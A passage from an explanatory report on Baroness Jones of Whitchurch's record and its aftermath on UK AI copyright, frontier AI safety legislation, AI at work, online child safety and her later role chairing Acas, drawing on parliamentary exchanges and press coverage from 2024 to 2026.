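Kidron accused Labour of blocking in government the copyright protection it had wanted in opposition. She quoted Jones's January 2024 hope for "long-overdue" protection and Labour's pre-election promise to "support, maintain and promote the UK's strong copyright regime".

The charge goes too far on disclosure, which neither statement mentioned. In January 2024 Jones had doubted whether the amendment before her was the right one, and Labour had never committed to making developers list their training material, so ministers could oppose Kidron's method without breaking a specific promise.

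She was right about urgency. In opposition, Jones had been ready to put copyright protection into a bill about digital competition, but in office she resisted adding it to a bill about data and asked for more time. The two front benches had largely swapped positions. In June 2025 Jones told peers that the problem was harder than they thought, while Camrose, who had said much the same as a minister, complained of a lack of "agility, boldness and imagination".

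The consultation is the best evidence for Kidron's case. The government preferred an exception for AI training, which would have weakened owners' control over their work. That preference is hard to reconcile with a promise to maintain a strong copyright regime. The government made this decision in an area outside Jones's listed responsibilities, so her speeches show that Labour's position moved after the election, but not whether she would have chosen the opt-out herself.

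### After the Act

The Lords had obtained a faster timetable and a broader report. Jones left the government that September, before any of the deadlines she had promised fell due. Her successors met them, issuing the progress statement on 15 December, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), and publishing the report and economic assessment on 18 March 2026. Wilkins (2026), in *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*, dates the start of the nine-month period to 19 June 2025, which makes 18 March the last permitted day.

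The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did not contain the solution Jones had said the extra time would produce. The government no longer preferred an opt-out, but it did not adopt another policy. Fairhurst (2026), in *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*, wrote that the government had "essentially binned all of its options" to see what happened in the courts, the economy and other countries. The UK Government's accompanying assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), offered an "illustration" of likely costs and benefits and identified where ministers needed more evidence. In the best-known British case, Getty Images against the AI company Stability AI, Getty dropped many of its most interesting claims at trial, and the High Court's judgment of November 2025 also left the main questions about training unresolved.

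The report found that creative industries wanted more transparency but disagreed about what developers should disclose and how. That lends some support to Jones's claim that the problem was harder than her critics allowed. But she had also told peers that Kyle meant to bring forward legislation "as soon as possible", and this has not happened. Kidron's June amendment would have required the government to publish a draft disclosure bill by mid-June 2026, and the May versions would have required draft regulations by June or September.

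Instead, on 27 August 2026 the government was still considering whether it had any role to play. It was replying to Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which asked for a legal duty of disclosure much like the one Kidron had proposed. Ministers accepted, as Kidron had argued throughout, that openness about training material could help copyright owners assert their rights. They were reviewing best practice and would consider a legal duty, but would not change copyright law unless they were confident that the changes would work and would support both the creative and AI industries.

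By October, after the government had reorganised its departments, it was not even clear which minister was in charge. On 13 October Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the culture committee, wrote to ask Ian Murray, the minister for creative industries, who was responsible (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). She also asked when the government would open the consultation it had planned for that summer on digital replicas, which are AI imitations of a person's face or voice. On 30 November Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and other performers wrote to Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, asking for a legal right to object to such replicas. "Currently, there are no protections in place," they wrote (quoted in Inquisitr, *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights*, 2026).

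## AI safety, work and online harm: her statements in office and since, 2024 to 2026

On 30 July 2024, three weeks into the job, Jones told peers how the new government planned to regulate AI, in reply to a question from Lord Knight (Parallel Parliament, 2024). She said the government would hold a public consultation, then pass a law with "targeted requirements on a handful of companies", the ones building the most powerful systems. The law would also put the AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, on a statutory footing.

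Ministers had set up the institute without an Act of Parliament, and companies gave it their models voluntarily. An Act would have made it harder for a later government to close the institute. Jones did not say whether the institute would also gain the power to require companies to hand over their models.

Her written answer the next day, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), argued that binding rules would also help growth by ending uncertainty for developers and strengthening public trust. Viscount Camrose, by then in opposition, had already questioned this, pointing to the enormous gap in AI investment between Britain and the countries covered by the EU's AI Act, and to Meta's decision to pause some of its AI training because of the Act. Jones replied that the EU's law was comprehensive, whereas Britain's would be "highly targeted". This difference, though real, did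 not explain why a narrow law would attract more investment than no law.

Peers also asked her about facial recognition, copyright and the use of AI in official decisions. Each time she referred them to the coming legislation or the consultation on it. A bill about a handful of model developers would have covered little of this, so the government would have needed either to broaden the bill or to legislate separately on these subjects.

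Lord Clement-Jones wanted safeguards equivalent to the EU's for live facial recognition, which picks out faces in a crowd as people pass. Jones said that each country should decide for itself and that data protection, equality and human rights law already applied, along with police guidance. She left open whether privacy needed more protection.

Her answer on election deepfakes was close to the one Camrose had given her in May 2024, when he relied on existing offences. In July she said the authorities had been well prepared for the election and that the Online Safety Act would make platforms remove illegal disinformation quickly, including material made with AI. The government was still assessing whether it needed further legislation. The duty covers only illegal material, which limits it considerably, because a fake clip of a politician does not break the law just by being misleading.

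Two later documents suggest a similar caution. In opposition, Jones had backed Clement-Jones's attempt to make public bodies publish details of their algorithms. When he tried again with his own bill, she wrote to Camrose on 6 January 2025 about the debate. In her letter, *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill*, she cited 14 newly published records as evidence of progress. In March 2025 Baroness Griffin asked about plans for an ethical framework for AI. In her reply of 10 April, published in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Jones presented ethical AI as a way to build confidence and encourage adoption, and emphasised "AI assurance", the testing and auditing of systems.

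### What became of the AI law

Jones made the original promise in the Lords, but other ministers gave most of the later answers about it. Lord Vallance told peers on 29 April 2025 that the government remained committed to AI legislation and was still refining its proposals (Parallel Parliament, 2025). On 21 July he said the government was preparing the consultation and that it would be "very wrong to try to rush this". Baroness Kidron pointed out in the same exchange that the timetable had already slipped (Parallel Parliament).

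The plan had also become less clear. In a written answer that June (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), Vallance said that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. Under that approach, the financial regulator would deal with AI in banking and the medical regulator with AI in hospitals. In July he spoke of "an AI Bill that would go across" these fields. Jones had described a much smaller bill, which the government could have drafted sooner.

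Viscount Colville, an independent peer, gave Vallance an example of the problem the smaller bill could have addressed. He said Google had signed a voluntary agreement to explain how it tested its frontier models, then released Gemini 2.5 without that explanation. He asked whether this strengthened the case for putting safety testing on a legal basis. Vallance agreed that safety was very important and described the institute's work with companies, which was also voluntary.

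Baroness Lloyd of Effra took over Jones's posts in both departments in September 2025. On 17 November, in an exchange about AI legislation, Lloyd told peers that she could not "confirm the timing of any such Bill" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025). Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative who has long campaigned for a general AI law, complained that Labour had adopted the last government's policy of "wait and see".

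By 16 July 2026 the government no longer mentioned the bill when asked about AI legislation. A minister instead cited a "regulation for growth Bill" and said the government would legislate "where we need to", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). One peer pointed out that the AI Security Institute, as it was now called, still had no power to compel companies to cooperate.

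Andy Burnham became prime minister that summer, and his government made mixed statements on further AI regulation. In September a spokesperson said that "we should not assume" existing rules would always be enough (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). Soon afterwards Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said at Labour's conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". His reasons, reported in Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026), were that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

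John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, thought Narayan was "overstating the position". If a developer trains on unlicensed work, the owners may sue, but the law does not forbid training as such. Narayan's argument also does not cover models that companies build abroad and sell in Britain, and most advanced models come from the United States and China.

On 12 October he sounded more willing to act, saying in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), "We will legislate wherever necessary." But his statement to Parliament the same day, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), described how the institute had kept its pre-release access to the most powerful models through weeks of talks with the AI companies and the US government.

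He also promised to look at strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects services such as energy, health and drinking water. The government tabled an amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to understand AI-related cyber incidents and stop them happening again. Smith (2026), in the critical opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it goes much further. If an energy company used an AI model, she writes, the developer could count as a critical supplier wherever it was based, and ministers could then inspect the developer, make it test its models and penalise it for refusing. If Smith is right, part of what Jones promised returned in a bill on a different subject, with little time for Parliament to examine it.

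A month later, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the UK still "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety". It identified ten missing measures, including a legal right of access to models, compulsory reporting of incidents and a power to stop a release. The right of access comes closest to what Jones had announced in 2024.

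The government responded in December by seeking agreement abroad first. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that ministers wanted to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to establish common standards. Four days later Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, who had headed one of Jones's two departments while she was a minister, told the BBC that it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) adds that he opposed a legal duty to test models before release and feared that Britain could lose access to them if it passed a law.

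Jones had argued almost the reverse, that binding rules would reassure business. Smith cites some evidence for Reynolds's fear, in research finding that, compared with the US, companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU. But the British delays happened without a frontier AI law, and the EU figure is only four points higher despite a much broader Act. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The real disagreement is over whether American companies would accept those terms or leave, which nobody has tested.

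### AI at work

In July 2024 Lord Hannett, a Labour peer, asked Jones about job losses and the timetable for regulation. She talked instead about employers' use of software to manage people, citing "very worrying cases where people have been sacked by a computer, sometimes incorrectly". She wanted people to have a greater right to deal with a human being, and hoped the coming data bill would cover some of these issues.

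The Data (Use and Access) Act did so only in part. Much like the Conservative bill that Labour had criticised, it allows more decisions to be made by computer alone but gives people a right to challenge them. The sacked worker can take the decision to a human being, but only after the computer has made it.

The other opportunity was the Employment Rights Bill, which Jones spent much of the summer of 2025 taking through the Lords. On 5 June she replied to a group of amendments on AI at work, three from Clement-Jones and eleven from Holmes. The two peers brought seven more on 21 July. Westminster Brief's *Baroness Jones of Whitchurch* lists the first group, and a second page of the same archive shows that she opened her July reply by assuring the peers that the government agreed with them on a point of principle. The bill became law later that year without a section on AI.

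At question time that same afternoon, Holmes had warned that an AI system can keep an applicant off a shortlist without the applicant ever knowing it was involved, and that no regulator is responsible for recruitment. Vallance answered that existing regulators were the experts and that the planned consultation would look at problems common to all kinds of AI. Data protection and equality law do apply to recruitment, but they are not much use to applicants who have no reason to suspect anything.

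The year before, Jones had proposed ten principles for the use of algorithms at work and had rejected the argument that it was too soon for detailed rules. In office she spoke for a government that preferred to deal with AI later, in a separate bill, which has not appeared. Her replies are therefore weak evidence that she had changed her mind, but the effect for workers was the same as if she had.

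The Employment Rights Bill offered some indirect protection. An employer defending a claim for unfair dismissal has to show that it had a fair reason and followed a reasonable procedure, which is hard to do if nobody can explain why the software selected that worker. On 16 July 2025 Jones told peers that this protection would begin on the first day of a job, "not two years, not six months". That November, after she had left office, the government settled for a six-month qualifying period.

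### Children's safety and sexual deepfakes

Online safety was part of Jones's own brief. In May and June 2025 she answered repeated questions in the Lords about Ofcom's children's codes. Ofcom, the communications regulator, wrote the codes to show platforms how to meet their duties to children under the Online Safety Act.

Her critics mostly thought the codes too weak or too slow. On 2 June a member of the Lords committee that examines regulations warned of possible gaps in what the codes required of platforms. Another peer said that Ofcom had identified livestreaming as a cause of harm, yet the codes did not make companies reduce the risk. Ofcom was planning to consult on additional measures, but the peer thought the matter too urgent to wait. A further complaint, on 11 June, was that campaigners had been told Ofcom would not consider their suggestions until the next round of rules, eighteen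 months away. Jones could do little to satisfy these critics, because an independent regulator had drafted the codes and reopening them would have delayed the protections they did contain.

On 21 July 2025 Jones moved the regulations for online safety "super-complaints", which allow certain organisations to complain to Ofcom about widespread problems. As a shadow minister she had argued for a similar right in data protection.

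Her clearest connection with the law on sexual deepfakes is her work on the Data Act, which made it an offence to create such an image of an adult without consent. Narayan later described himself as "the minister who banned" using AI to make these images. Parliament had passed the offence before he joined the government, but Jones's successors brought it into force.

### Back on the backbenches

Jones's last major task as a minister was the Employment Rights Bill's third reading in the Lords on 3 September 2025. She left the government four days later, in a wider reshuffle. One minister told the Lords that week that she had done both jobs "brilliantly", and another said in January 2026 that the country had good reason to be grateful for her work on the bill.

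As a backbencher she no longer had to defend agreed policy, so her questions are a better guide to her concerns. On 17 November 2025 she asked Lloyd whether the government was regularly stress-testing the threat from "pernicious actors" misusing AI, to prevent "any catastrophic incidents", and whether the lessons, "if they exist", would inform future legislation.

Lloyd said that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 frontier models and worked closely with the National Cyber Security Centre and the government's defence laboratory. Her answer covered testing models but not rehearsing how the country would cope with an attack. On legislation she said only that the institute's research would continue to inform the government's approach. The question was a friendly one from a recent colleague, but it concerned a real gap. Eleven months later Narayan announced that the government was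 taking "the first steps" towards a plan for responding when AI agents cause serious harm.

Jones joined the Lords Science and Technology Committee on 27 January 2026, according to UK Parliament. On 25 February she asked about the effect of AI on jobs in different parts of the country. The minister thanked her for her work on AI in government and said that a new AI and the Future of Work Unit would work with regional mayors so that AI strengthened local economies.

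On 8 September 2026, Jones asked what assessment the government had made of the security risks of relying on American technology suppliers, given that the "current US regime" was trying to protect its technology "from external regulation". As a minister in May 2025, she had defended a "historic" trade deal with the same administration. Three months after her question, Reynolds treated dependence on American models as a reason to avoid regulating them.

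### Acas

By then she was chairing Acas, the Advisory, Conciliation and Arbitration Service. Its staff advise employers and workers and try to settle disputes before they lead to a strike or an employment tribunal. Claimants must notify Acas before bringing most kinds of tribunal claim, including unfair dismissal. Tribunals also take account of its code on disciplinary procedures.

Her first speech in the Lords after becoming chair of Acas was on 20 May 2026, in the debate on the King's Speech, which sets out the government's programme. She welcomed its focus on reforming public services and reminded peers that Acas was independent. She had particular reason to say so because Acas needs the trust of both employers and unions, and she had spent 27 years as a union official and later taken a bill strengthening workers' rights through the Lords for a Labour government.

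She has kept speaking on employment law. On 2 July 2026 she argued that managers needed better training in dealing with conflict before disputes could "fester and become entrenched". On 22 July she declared her Acas post before speaking on two sets of rules that would help put the Employment Rights Act into practice, one on how trade unions may hold their votes and one on unfair dismissal.
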